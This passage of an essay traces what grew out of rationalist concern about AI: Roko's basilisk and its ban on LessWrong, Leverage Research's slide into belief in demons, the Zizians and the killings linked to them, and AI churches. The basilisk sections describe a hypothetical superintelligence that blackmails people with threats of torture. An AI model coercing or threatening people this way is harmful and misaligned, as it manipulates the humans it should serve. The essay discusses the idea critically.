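The story has a judge and a hell, but most of the LessWrong users who discussed it rejected it, so they adopted the religious form more than the belief. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, goes further in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He calls the basilisk "AI hell" and ranks it above an actual AI church as an attempt to organise a community of believers. But he doesn't identify any members, and the basilisk has no leader, no meetings and no one to collect money.

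Roko's argument has more in common with religion in how the duty begins. Some Christians have held that people who never heard the gospel can't be blamed for not believing it, so on this view a missionary brings danger as well as hope. Under Roko's argument, too, a person becomes liable to punishment by learning what she ought to do. She can't decline the duty as she could an invitation to join a group, because she has already read the argument. The basilisk is also a poor way to recruit people, because a sincere believer who told her friends about it would think she was exposing them to torture.

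### The ban

That was partly why Yudkowsky was so angry. "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," he began his reply to Roko. He told readers, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the threat. He deleted the post and the discussion under it. In a notice quoted in *Don't read this post* (Singler, 2016), he wrote that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

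According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for the ban. He didn't want more people to have nightmares, he worried that somebody might find a version of the argument that worked, and he was outraged that Roko had published something Roko himself thought could get readers tortured. Yudkowsky later said that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and that it had never occurred to him that Roko's version might be right.

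Some LessWrong users doubted this account because in 2010 he had written that the post potentially gave superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". But he also wrote that year that he doubted anyone knew enough for the threat to work. These comments fit someone who rejected Roko's version but feared that a better one might exist. Critics who say he believed in the basilisk are claiming more than the comments show.

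The ban lasted until October 2015 and made the idea famous. In 2014 *Slate* called the idea "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Deleting the discussion had also removed the refutations, so frightened readers couldn't find them on LessWrong. Some emailed RationalWiki, whose editors wrote a guide to help calm them. RationalWiki also described the argument as a reason to give money to the cause, but Bensinger says nobody has produced an example of anyone using it that way.

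The ban provoked one real threat. A user who objected to the censorship said they would make a catastrophe slightly more likely each time a post was deleted. They planned to do this by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting harmful regulations passed, but Yudkowsky didn't give in.

### Who was frightened, and who acted

The idea badly upset some people. Roko reported that one person at the institute had terrible nightmares about being punished this way, and RationalWiki heard from distressed readers, though it doesn't give a number. Roko deleted all his posts and later wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas". A later LessWrong post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, considers whether its readers are already "ensnared". But the claim that LessWrong as a whole was terrified rests almost entirely on the ban.

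In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 331 of the 1,606 people who answered a question about the basilisk said they had felt some anxiety about it, and more than half of those said they worried about everything. The survey also asked people for the longest time they had spent worrying about it. Of 1,518 people, 1,425 said an hour or less, including 714 who had never worried. Another 80 gave times from a day to a week, and 13 said a month or longer. The people the basilisk hurt most may have left the site by then, so the survey could have missed them.

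Seventy-five respondents, about 5 per cent of those who answered, called the argument correct without qualification, and some of them may have been joking. The 75 reported giving a total of about $6,600 to MIRI, as the institute was by then called. This was an average of $88 each, although Roko's AI would have expected them to give everything they could spare.

Others reacted in ways that did not help the AI. Some tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that it could never reconstruct them. Ziz LaSota, who gave the Zizians their name, came to fear that hostile AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. One LessWrong user wrote that, because of the basilisk, they wouldn't contribute to alignment even if they could.

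## Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders has written that he visited the Singularity Institute in March 2011 and taught at a rationality camp that summer. That year he founded Leverage Research, which recruited from the same circles but hoped to save the world by working out how minds and societies function. At its peak, almost 45 people belonged to it or its surrounding projects. It broke up in 2019, after some of these people came to believe they could catch demons from one another.

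The fullest history is Lydia Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, which appeared in July 2026. Laurenson is a close friend of one of her main sources and writes that she has sensed "demonic" things herself. David Morris called her history "friendly" in *Crying Through the Walls*. But professional fact-checkers reviewed it, and much of what it reports reflects poorly on Leverage.

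### The plan

Anders had planned his life in his teens. He would work out philosophy, then psychology, then how groups and societies work, and finally assemble teams to improve the world. He later drew the plan as a diagram that runs from a box marked "Answer all philosophical questions" to one marked "Improve the world as much as possible".

According to Laurenson, he told the software billionaire Jaan Tallinn in 2012 that the world's worst problems persist mainly because people don't understand human behaviour. He also showed Tallinn a spreadsheet that recorded more than 100 hours of his own work each week. Tallinn gave him $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel gave several hundred thousand more.

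In *Leverage Research*, an anonymous critic (throwaway, 2018) wrote that the organization spent $2.02 million from 2012 to 2016 and that a related institute spent another $310,000. The post also counted more than 100 person-years of work since 2011, an average of about 13 people. If the average was similar in the years with spending figures, combined spending on all costs was about $35,000 a year per person, so few of them can have earned much.

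AI was a small part of Leverage's plan. In *Introducing Leverage Research*, a 2012 LessWrong post, Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute welcomed a group that worked on existential risk "among other things". Nevin Freeman, the fifth employee, gave half his salary to people working on AI before redirecting it to Anders. He used to tell recruits they could work on making AI go well, or on ageing, factory farming or the decay of modern society. Most of the researchers dropped AI early because they concluded nobody could pursue it safely.

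Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who joined in 2019 after running the Centre for Effective Altruism, listed the founding team's worries as global poverty, totalitarianism and nuclear war. She described psychology, sociology and research methods as the most promising lines of work. She was writing as Leverage's spokesperson, but *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous 2021 post by an outsider with friends inside, gave a similar picture. According to the post, Leverage aimed to discover theories of human behaviour, build up power and then take over the government of the United States or the world, so that humanity would coordinate better.

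Leverage is therefore poor evidence about what belief in superintelligence does to people, but better evidence about what happens when a group thinks it alone can save the world, whatever the threat. According to the anonymous post, members saw Leverage as "the only real shot at saving the world". Anyone who believed this had a reason to give everything to Leverage in particular.

### Connection Theory, charting and debugging

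Anders had drafted Connection Theory as a graduate student. According to the theory, people have basic goals and act in whatever way they believe will achieve them. Even a harmful habit would therefore make sense given the person's beliefs, and changing the right belief should end the habit.

Charting was a way to find that belief by drawing a diagram of boxes and arrows that connected a person's actions to her beliefs and goals. Freeman, for example, felt uncomfortable whenever he walked past strangers. He and a colleague traced the feeling to his beliefs about how society decides that certain people are creepy. They discussed these beliefs until he felt them change, which came with waves of tingling and a sudden calm. Afterwards he was noticeably less anxious in public.

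Another technique, belief reporting, was supposed to reveal a person's underlying beliefs. Brennan describes it as setting a firm intention to tell the truth and then saying what you "really" believe. But a passing mood can produce the same answer as a settled belief. Someone briefly irritated with her partner might report that she didn't love him, and leave him because of it.

Leverage also used belief reporting on people who hadn't joined. One applicant for a fellowship it helped run wrote, in a comment on throwaway's post, that the interviewers spent about 25 minutes teaching the technique and making the applicant try it. The applicant came away feeling "humiliated and manipulated". Another described the exercise as demanding vulnerability from someone trying to impress an employer.

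Members used these tools to "debug" one another, as people around MIRI and CFAR did, and most hoped to work harder and achieve more. Some sessions lasted six hours or longer. Brennan heard of trainers who broke people down in such sessions while panic attacks from their own debugging kept the trainers awake.

Tyler Alterman had left academic psychology, worried that so many of its findings failed to replicate. Anders asked him to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then taking another with the same result. He asked how many pills Alterman would need to take before he believed they worked without a controlled trial. Alterman and others concluded that they could look for very large effects and skip the trials.

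This works for levitation because people never float otherwise, but a long talk with a sympathetic colleague can relieve anxiety whatever theory the colleague holds. One researcher charted her beliefs about her cluster headaches in 2016 and told Laurenson eight years later that the headaches were much better. It would be natural for her to be impressed, but headaches can also improve for reasons nobody notices.

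LessWrong readers had raised a similar doubt years earlier, according to a commenter on *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*, a 2021 essay by Cathleen, Leverage's former head of operations. Yudkowsky asked what Connection Theory predicted that ordinary cognitive science did not. Anders replied, roughly, that the theory made no new general predictions, but that a detailed map of someone's beliefs allowed good predictions about that person. Another reader pointed out that knowing a lot about someone helps you predict their behaviour even if your theory is wrong.

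### Work, home and therapy

Early members remember having a wonderful time. They sang sea shanties, put on plays and went out to Denny's at two in the morning. Emily Crotteau, who deferred a biology PhD and joined in 2015, called the early years "very, very idyllic". She and her colleagues watched a video called "How to Start a Cult" more than once so that they wouldn't become one.

Many of them lived in a four-storey apartment building that Leverage ran beside Lake Merritt in Oakland. According to the anonymous 2021 post, perhaps half the members lived there, and Leverage particularly encouraged new members to move in. In 2018 Anders said that less than a third of staff lived there. Foreign employees also needed their jobs to keep their visas.

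Colleagues dated one another, and Anders had relationships with people who worked for him. In April 2018 one of them discovered that he had begun a secret romance with another colleague. He told Laurenson that this was "the worst thing I've done". Many members thought his romances influenced how he allocated the organisation's resources.

Members disagree about how far their managers controlled the therapy. According to the anonymous post, Leverage expected everyone on the payroll to have sessions with a trainer who also judged their work. A former member who posts as prevlev anon denies this and says that training was optional, people could choose their trainer, and trainers were not managers. Leverage was loosely run, so both could be describing what they saw. Even on the second account, members shared their worst fears with a colleague who was possibly also a housemate.

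People Cathleen had supported for years began to exclude her and blame her for problems. Some hinted at things her trainers had come to believe about her "mental setup", but nobody would say what these were, so she couldn't answer them. By the time she wrote her essay, only one other person from Leverage had got in touch just to see how she was.

Members also signed agreements that stopped them publishing almost anything. The anonymous post mentions someone who received a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog on unrelated subjects. In the discussion headed *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who visited for a couple of months in 2014 recalled people working about 80 hours a week, but saw no secrecy agreement. Members could leave, but one who quit could lose her salary, her room and most of her friends at once, and she would have trouble explaining to a new employer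 what she had been doing.

### From metaphor to demons

In 2015 a funder with an interest in energy healing introduced some of the researchers to a healer. Alterman expected "complete hippie nonsense" but ended up twitching on the floor in a trance. Around him, colleagues whom outsiders compared to robots wept. Two years later the same funder sent a practitioner of "bodywork", a kind of therapeutic touch. Leverage combined bodywork with charting to reach parts of the mind its members had found hard to examine.

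On 4 July 2018 Crotteau called a meeting about safety. Her list of side effects included fever, nausea and fear, and her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. She wanted to slow the research down. She says Anders reproached her afterwards for making people less willing to experiment. Anders says he thought she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. In 2017 he had promised Thiel that Leverage would find or train ten "masters" of their fields within three years, and bodywork impressed funders more quickly than anything else.

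Leverage's researchers thought that mental habits could pass between people through slight changes of expression and other signals that nobody consciously notices. This is plausible, since most people have picked up a mood from a friend. According to Brennan, the researchers at first called such habits "demons" as a metaphor, and over time many of them came to believe that occult practices were a powerful way to manipulate the unconscious.

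Some of their experiences seemed to support this. During one bodywork session, Anders pictured a warehouse full of conveyor belts. When he described it to Crotteau and another colleague, they exclaimed that he had found the warehouse, because they had pictured one too. But they said so only after hearing his description, and the three of them had spent years discussing the contents of one another's minds. When Freeman asked people who claimed to sense information at a distance whether anyone was standing behind a wall, they brought him other examples instead, and he could always think of an ordinary explanation.

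Members began to call the things they perceived "intention objects". Some concluded that these were contagious, and that angry colleagues might pass them on deliberately. James Dama, who had a doctorate in chemical physics, developed a model of how they spread, based on viruses. The model could be logical even if the objects did not exist. He also organised meetings where representatives of the different groups exchanged reports of containment.

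Tee Barnett's subgroup told him that he was picking up objects and infecting the others. He couldn't have shown that he was clean, since feeling nothing didn't count as evidence. When they asked him to stay away from a good friend, he refused and left the subgroup. His colleagues may have been sincere. Barnett himself compared them to people who believe in germs and have to deal with a sick person who doesn't.

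By late 2018, members were calling the conflict the "Intention War". Brennan heard that even deciding who would get the groceries meant working around people's beliefs about demons and magic. On 30 June 2019, Anders called everyone together and, in tears, took their photographs down from a wall that showed who worked with whom. He told Laurenson that he had decided to end the project after seeing how worn down one of the psychology leaders was. Hesketh-Rowe's official explanation was that Leverage needed more central management, but its teams had grown too far apart to want it.

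### Curzi's account and the replies

Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, published an essay of more than 8,000 words about Leverage in October 2021. In passages that Laurenson quotes, she described "many months of near constant terror at being mentally invaded". For months, she had prayed for hours on most nights to get rid of demons she thought she had caught from other members. She recognised in herself symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and many items from a list of after-effects of leaving a cult. Her essay prompted Jessica Taylor to write about MIRI.

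Some rationalists responded by offering a $100,000 bounty for negative information about Leverage, and later extended it to positive information. The person who had visited in 2014 wrote that much of Curzi's account was true and that the rest fitted what they had seen, though they had heard no talk of demons. Several of Curzi's former colleagues were grateful to her for speaking but disputed the details of her account. One, from her working group, said that many of her specific claims were the opposite of what had happened.

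Curzi also believed that at least one person had suffered a "psychic break". Laurenson contacted the person Curzi probably meant, who denied it. That person's boss said they had worked normally throughout. Neither is a neutral witness, but nobody has claimed that a professional diagnosed psychosis in any member.

In 2022, Anders published the findings of an internal inquiry. A board member of Leverage's sister company, Paradigm Academy, had contacted 45 current and former members and interviewed 15. According to the summary in LessWrong's *Leverage Research*, almost all of the 15 described their experience as positive overall, and most thought Curzi was honestly trying to describe her own. The inquiry estimated that three to five of about 43 members had very negative experiences, mostly between 2017 and 2019. It attributed many of the bad experiences to the difficulty of an intense and unusual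 project and of psychological self-improvement.

Three to five out of 43 is 7 to 12 per cent, which would alarm most employers. The true figure could be higher, because people Leverage had hurt had good reason not to discuss it with a board member of its sister company. Crotteau and Dama, who have since married, took part and say the inquiry whitewashed what happened. Neither feels fully recovered. Dama still has panic attacks so severe that he can't drive.

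Other members benefited. Prevlev anon's social anxiety eased after one session and stayed lower. Otherwise, this member found the training helpful but unspectacular, with "no magic self-improvement sauce". Both this account and Curzi's can be true, because Curzi belonged to a different part of a very loose organisation, or at least had a very different experience there.

### Groups with outside goals

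Those differences make a comparison possible, because Leverage's subgroups shared a founder, techniques and, often, a building. Brennan's interviewees said that within Leverage, too, the groups with practical goals in the outside world tended to do better. Members themselves recognised that the groups that held ten-hour debugging sessions were "cultier".

The usual example of a healthier group is Reserve, a cryptocurrency company that Freeman, Alterman and others founded in 2018 to earn money for Leverage's projects. It worked on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a steadier value than most. Everyone can see when a stablecoin's price collapses, but a person debugging her own mind can always find another flaw. Leverage told newcomers who heard screaming through the walls that this was a standard result of the psychology programme. Reserve's money came too late to save the original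 Leverage, but the company survived, and Freeman still runs it.

This is only a partial test, because people mostly chose their own groups. Freeman asked for experiments with walls while others carried iron nails to ground their energy, so Reserve may have attracted the sceptics. Brennan's interviewees also knew how each group had turned out when they described it.

Dama's case is harder to explain by self-selection. He moved to California in 2017 to join a startup incubator and planned to learn the psychology on the side. The incubator soon fell apart, so he joined the psychology programme full time. He had terrifying nightmares long before Leverage and may have been more vulnerable than most, but he hadn't set out to spend his days examining his own and his colleagues' minds.

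The timing also complicates the comparison. Members had been charting one another from the beginning, but most of the worst experiences came after they began bodywork. Studying themselves may have done much less damage before they added a technique that left people shaking and taught them to trust what they saw in a trance. By then they also had years of grudges and broken romances that they could interpret as attacks.

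The psychology programme had to satisfy outside funders, but they could watch an impressive demonstration without learning whether Leverage could train anyone to be a master of anything. Dama had also judged Leverage by a demonstration when he was being recruited. A bodyworker rested his hands on him very lightly, and Dama got up feeling as if he had just woken from a month's sleep. Coffee suddenly made him jittery, and he took this as proof that "there is something real here".

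## The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose circle of vegan anarchists, most of them transgender and several with backgrounds in computing, whom US authorities link to six violent deaths in 2022 and 2025. They came out of the rationalist community and get their name from Ziz LaSota, a blogger whom the authorities describe as their leader. People in the circle don't use the name. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that LaSota's lawyers have said in court filings that she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. By mid-November 2026, no court had convicted anyone of any of the killings, and no prosecutor had charged LaSota with one.

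### From a tugboat to Vallejo

LaSota arrived in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 with a computer engineering degree and a past internship at NASA. She had read LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and wanted to join the people who were trying to save the world. Housing was very expensive, so in 2017 she and some friends tried living on boats, a project they called the Rationalist Fleet. They bought a 1940s tugboat and sailed it down from Alaska, but couldn't keep it in repair. After abandoning it, some of them moved into trailers and converted box trucks.

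LaSota was also falling out with the organisations she had hoped to join. Anna Salamon of CFAR tried to keep her out of a fellowship because of her strange beliefs and her behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. Other staff then raised concerns, and CFAR stopped inviting her. LaSota and her friends accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women, ignoring animal welfare and using donors' money to buy off a former employee who had made accusations against MIRI's leaders.

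In November 2019 LaSota and three others, some of them in robes and masks, protested at a retreat in Occidental, California, where CFAR was holding an event. Police wrongly believed that the protesters were armed and sent a SWAT team to the site, where a group of children was also staying. The four later sued Sonoma County, alleging wrongful arrest, excessive force and mockery for being transgender, but the court dismissed the suit. In 2026 one of the four pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges.

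Curtis Lind, who kept a boat in the same harbour as the tug, let some of the group move onto a lot he owned in Vallejo. He later sued them for unpaid rent. On 15 November 2022, by his own account, they called him over to fix a water leak and attacked him. Lind, who was 80, had about fifty puncture wounds and a sword through his body, and he lost the sight of one eye. He had started carrying a pistol after a tenant allegedly brandished a knife at him, and he shot two of the people involved, killing one of them, Emma Borhanian. Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with her murder, on the theory that their attack had caused Lind to shoot.

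Three months earlier, Borhanian had reported that LaSota had drowned in a boating accident. LaSota was alive, and police spoke to her during the Vallejo investigation but did not charge her.

### Pennsylvania and Vermont

On New Year's Eve 2022, somebody shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko in their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. It was the thirtieth birthday of their only child, Michelle, who lived in Vermont and had become friendly with LaSota that year. A few hours before the shooting, her mother had texted her to say she was sorry about the rift between them. In June 2026, prosecutors charged Michelle with both murders.

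A neighbour's doorbell camera filmed two people getting out of a car, and prosecutors say one of them can be heard saying "Mom". PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Zajko's phone stayed in Vermont and shell casings from the house matched a gun that someone had fired at her Vermont home. Investigators also say they recovered a list of mistakes, which included leaving the casings behind. But WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* quotes the district attorney, Tanner Rouse, as saying "we don't have a smoking gun." He said he didn't know who Zajko's accomplices were, and Law&Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down* reports that investigators aren't sure who fired.

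Zajko says she is innocent and has suggested in court filings that her father might have shot her mother and then himself. Prosecutors say the gun is still missing. If so, somebody else must have taken it, which makes her suggestion hard to believe, though no jury has heard the evidence.

In January 2023 police found LaSota at the same Pennsylvania hotel as Zajko and charged LaSota with obstructing the investigation. She spent several months in jail before a judge reduced her bail. By the end of the year she had stopped coming to court.

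Lind had survived the attack in Vallejo, and prosecutors expected him to be an important witness. On 17 January 2025 somebody stabbed him to death outside his lot. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, and allege that he killed Lind to stop him from testifying.

Three days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland pulled over a car in Coventry, Vermont. The driver was Teresa Youngblut, who had apparently applied for a marriage licence with Snyder. The passenger was Ophelia Bauckholt, a gifted German mathematician who had worked as a trader in New York. WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) reports that the authorities had been watching the two for days, after a hotel employee saw Youngblut with a gun and both of them in black tactical gear. Maland stopped them to check Bauckholt's immigration status, because a government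 database wrongly listed her visa as expired. Prosecutors say Youngblut opened fire. Maland and Bauckholt both died, and Youngblut was wounded.

In a July 2026 filing, Youngblut's attorney wrote that there were "reasons to question the accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). According to *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026), he had been waiting 18 months for the government to share its evidence and worried that officers might delete material from their personal phones. That September, Judge Christina Reiss held the first hearing in more than a year. She said she would no longer leave the exchange of evidence unsupervised, and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

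| Date and place | Who died | The case in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, whom Lind shot | Two alleged attackers due for trial in January 2027; one also faces a charge of attempted escape |
| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Michelle Zajko faces murder charges and denies them |
| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge |
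| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder; prosecutors want the death penalty |

The wire services therefore count six deaths, including two members of the circle. Andy Ngo, a writer hostile to the group with a forthcoming book about it, counts eight. He doesn't list them in Ngo Comment's *Elusive Trans Death Cult Members Seen on Video for First Time*, but he mentions two suicides and blames them on "brainwashing", which would account for the difference. One suicide in 2018 is well documented, and an anonymous rationalist blamed it on one of the group's practices. That is a serious accusation, but a suicide should not be counted as a killing.

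LaSota's own charges are much less serious than the headlines suggest. In February 2025 police in Frostburg, Maryland, arrested her with Zajko and another friend, Daniel Blank, after a landowner complained that they were living in box trucks on his property. The state charged all three with trespassing and with gun and drug offences. Federal prosecutors also charged LaSota with possessing guns while a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She pleaded not guilty. The federal case stalled in 2026 over whether she was mentally fit for trial. On 12 November, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported that she would represent herself.

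Ngo, in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, agrees with Fenton about that and gives further details that need checking against the court file. He reports that Maryland suspended its state case in August. He also cites a motion in which LaSota's lawyer estimated that the sentencing guidelines would recommend 15 to 21 months if a jury convicted her, when she had already spent about 20 months in jail. Ngo says LaSota faces no murder charge, and he would presumably have reported one, since he calls the group a "cult" throughout.

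### How the beliefs fit together

LaSota came to California because she thought AI was the most important problem in the world. Roko's basilisk had frightened her, but she also wrote on her blog that she would accept torture or death if saving the world required it. Someone who has really accepted this has little reason to fear eviction. Such a person has also gone, without anyone asking, from "this matters most" to "I owe everything".

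She and her friends gave animals roughly the moral standing that others give people, so animals needed saving too. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten for every person alive. Anyone who sees each of those deaths as a murder will see people who buy meat as paying for murder. This view also changes what would count as a good outcome from AI. If a superintelligence faithfully did what humanity wants, and humanity still wanted meat, it could spread factory farming across the galaxy. So when the group complained that MIRI ignored animals, they were objecting to the goal of MIRI's whole project. The coherent extrapolated volition that Yudkowsky hoped an AI would follow might well not include factory farms, but nobody can be sure.

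The group also believed that each person has two selves, one in each half of the brain. The two could differ in values and gender, and either could be "good" or "evil". Members tried to put one half to sleep while the other stayed awake, which they thought would free the mind and strengthen their commitment. Dolphins and some birds sleep this way, but nobody has shown that people can, and a person who tries will mostly lose sleep.

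A member would find an idea like this very hard to check. If a friend tells her that half of her is evil, her objection might come from the evil half. LaSota's treatment of the 2018 suicide shows the same problem, because neither of her explanations counted against the sleep technique. In a discussion with Salamon, she cited the death as proof that the technique worked, and on her blog she wrote that the member had done it incorrectly.

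### "Always escalate"

According to Brennan, the Zizians believed in an obscure version of decision theory under which you should always escalate when someone threatens you. It grew out of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky advised ignoring blackmail, but the Zizians went further and held that the victim should retaliate, whatever the consequences.

Always fighting back can make sense. Suppose a bully demands $100 from you, and a fight would cost you $10,000. If you always pay, you lose $100 each time. If every bully knows you will always fight, none of them bothers you, so you never have to fight and you lose nothing.

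This works only if the bullies know you will fight. If one in a hundred makes the demand anyway, your policy of fighting costs you $100 on average, the same as paying. If one in ten does, it costs you $1,000. The more a fight would cost, the more accurately the bullies have to predict what you will do. US agencies value one life at roughly $10 million when deciding on safety rules. If a fight would cost you that much and $10,000 of rent is at stake, fighting is the better policy only when fewer than one landlord in a thousand wrongly expects you to pay.

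Real landlords can't predict their tenants nearly that well. Lind had probably never heard of timeless decision theory, and a court hears a claim for unpaid rent in the same way whether or not the tenant would rather die than move out. Police officers have their own policy of not backing down when somebody draws a gun, and if both sides always escalate, they get the fight that the theory was supposed to prevent. So even a person who accepts timeless decision theory has no reason to behave like this towards people who can't predict her decisions. Yudkowsky had made much the same point about the basilisk.

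The argument is missing two other steps. Under Yudkowsky's rule, people should accept trades that benefit both sides, and a landlord who asks for rent is asking for his half of a trade. Yudkowsky's later rule for unfair demands makes them only slightly unprofitable, and following it doesn't require destroying the person who makes them.

### What caused the violence

Brennan's interviewees were "unequivocal" that the violence came from this theory, and Brennan agrees from personal experience. Brennan points out that members had argued for the theory seriously and coherently for years before anyone was hurt, and that some became violent when nobody was in a position to coerce them. Snyder is the main example, because before his arrest he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog.

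Brennan connects this to two habits that rationalists admire. "Taking ideas seriously" means noticing everything that follows from a belief and acting on it. "Agency" means pursuing your goals even when that requires unusual behaviour or breaking rules. Brennan thinks the same habits helped rationalists to be right early about COVID-19 and AI. But a mistake in decision theory that would do little harm in a mathematics thesis can kill someone if its author acts on it.

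The argument from Snyder is weaker than it looks. He hasn't been convicted of anything, and if he did apply to marry Youngblut, he knew at least one member of the circle well. Many criminals with no interest in decision theory have also had the motive that prosecutors allege, silencing a witness.

The group did not always escalate. After the 2019 arrests, they filed a lawsuit. LaSota avoided a fight when she reportedly faked her death in 2022 and later skipped court. In Frostburg, police arrested three people without a shootout, though prosecutors accuse them of illegally possessing guns. The theory may have made violence seem reasonable to people who were already considering it, but it doesn't explain when they would use it.

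It explains the Pennsylvania shooting least well. Rita Zajko's last message to her daughter was an apology, which is hard to read as a threat. *Delaware County woman charged in 2022 New Years Eve shooting of parents* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the authorities had released no motive. Law&Crime places the family's estrangement in early 2022 and the daughter's involvement with the group over the course of that year, so the group may not have caused the estrangement.

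The other explanations are all partly right. Poverty and high rents led some of the group to live on Lind's land. But poverty can't explain the involvement of Bauckholt, who gave up a job at a trading firm, or Zajko, who, according to PhillyVoice, left behind a car with $40,000 in it when she disappeared before her parents' funeral. The rent dispute explains why Lind was the victim in Vallejo, but it can't explain the attack by itself, because American landlords file millions of eviction cases a year and hardly any end in an attempted killing.

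Isolation probably did more. Bauckholt cut off her friends in the autumn of 2023, and Youngblut did the same in May 2024. A person who still sees her old friends has someone to tell her to pay the rent or move out. Brennan thinks that isolation made the group's beliefs seem more plausible and that the sleep practices made members less able to reason about them. A CFAR employee said LaSota sought out "smart, mostly autistic-ish trans women who were extremely vulnerable and isolated", and LaSota wrote that trans women were uniquely suited to AI safety research. That would have appealed to someone whose family had rejected her. Brennan's explanation is more convincing than Ngo's, which treats the members' gender as part of what made them dangerous. Transgender people are often cut off by their families, so a group that accepts them can seem like a refuge, and they have fewer places to go if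 it turns out badly.

The role of mental illness is harder to determine. Courts ordered assessments of LaSota and one of the California defendants, but these test whether a person can follow a trial and help with her own defence, and reveal little about her state of mind years earlier. US courts let defendants represent themselves only if they are fit for trial, so the ruling of 12 November suggests the judge considered LaSota fit.

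These causes could reinforce one another. An ordinary dispute gave the group an opponent. They believed, based on the theory, that they should not back down, and they had few friends left who would have disagreed. Answering each threat with a bigger one could also create new threats. After the attack, Lind was a witness as well as a landlord. Some of the group were also wanted by the police, so even a traffic stop could look like a threat.

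That account is a guess, because little is known about life inside the group. No list of rules has become public, and nobody has described a punishment for leaving. Brennan wrote in 2025 that the Zizians had no former members, but in April 2026 one of the four protesters from Occidental told *Rolling Stone* that they had broken off contact in 2022, before the attack on Lind. No report links that person to the later deaths.

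The Maryland defendants, at least, have stayed loyal. At a hearing in January 2026, WTOP News reports, they asked to prepare their defence together, and LaSota said she would "repudiate any notion of protecting me from our codefendants". Zajko agreed. The jail had kept her apart from the other two for almost a year, so LaSota can't have been pressuring her in person during that time. But the three also have practical reasons to cooperate, since they face the same charges.

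### What the fear of AI contributed

None of the dead worked on AI, except perhaps members of the group itself. If fear of superintelligence had been the motive, the victims would probably have been people building it. The group came closest to targeting such people in 2019, when it protested against an organisation that taught reasoning to people worried about AI, but its complaints were about discrimination, animals and money.

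Fear of AI seems to have done much to bring the group together but rather little to determine who got hurt. The attack on Lind could have happened even if they had never heard of superintelligence but had still been isolated, furious about meat and convinced that they must never back down. Thousands of people fear AI without believing that they must never back down, and they live ordinary lives.

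The belief about AI could have played a larger part in the killings. By the estimate that an evening of AI safety work saves 10,000 lives, a year in prison would mean 3.65 million lives not saved. Someone who believed this about her own work could see anyone who threatened her freedom as a threat to the world, whether he was a landlord, a witness or a border agent. This would explain why people with no connection to AI could become victims. LaSota's willingness to suffer anything for the world shows that she, at least, thought the stakes were that high. But nobody has produced a message or blog post in which a member justifies one of these killings by its effect on AI, and until one comes out at trial, the explanation remains speculative.

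### The warnings

The rationalist community broke with LaSota three years before anyone died violently. After the protest in Occidental, an anonymous member published a warning that coined the name "Zizians" and called the group a cult. The group accused CFAR's staff of lying to the police about weapons in order to provoke an armed response against them. Salamon has since compared the Zizians' beliefs to those of a doomsday cult.

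The warnings that the group was dangerous were correct, and anyone who looked LaSota up could find out what other rationalists thought of her. The break also had a downside, because Salamon and her colleagues were among the few people who understood LaSota's ideas well enough to argue with her about them, and the two sides had hardly any contact after 2019. More arguing probably would not have helped, since Salamon had already tried it.

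People could still read LaSota's writing after she was kept out of events. Bauckholt became interested in the community after going to a CFAR event in 2019, the year of the protest, and still ended up in LaSota's circle. Snyder seems to have found her ideas mostly through her blog. From jail, he dictated to reporters a 1,500-word letter addressed to Yudkowsky, saying he had once been Yudkowsky's follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

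## Churches that worship AI

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, registered a religious corporation in California called Way of the Future. Its purpose was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society through worship of it. Yudkowsky had wanted no chanting around his project, and most people who take superintelligence seriously dislike being compared to a religion, but Levandowski invited the comparison. His church demanded almost nothing of anyone and may never have had a congregation.

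### A church on paper

Levandowski helped found Google's self-driving programme in 2009 and received more than $120 million in incentive pay. He left in 2016 to start Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought for $680 million. By the start of 2017, his church still had no building, liturgy or website, according to The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, the fullest account of the church.

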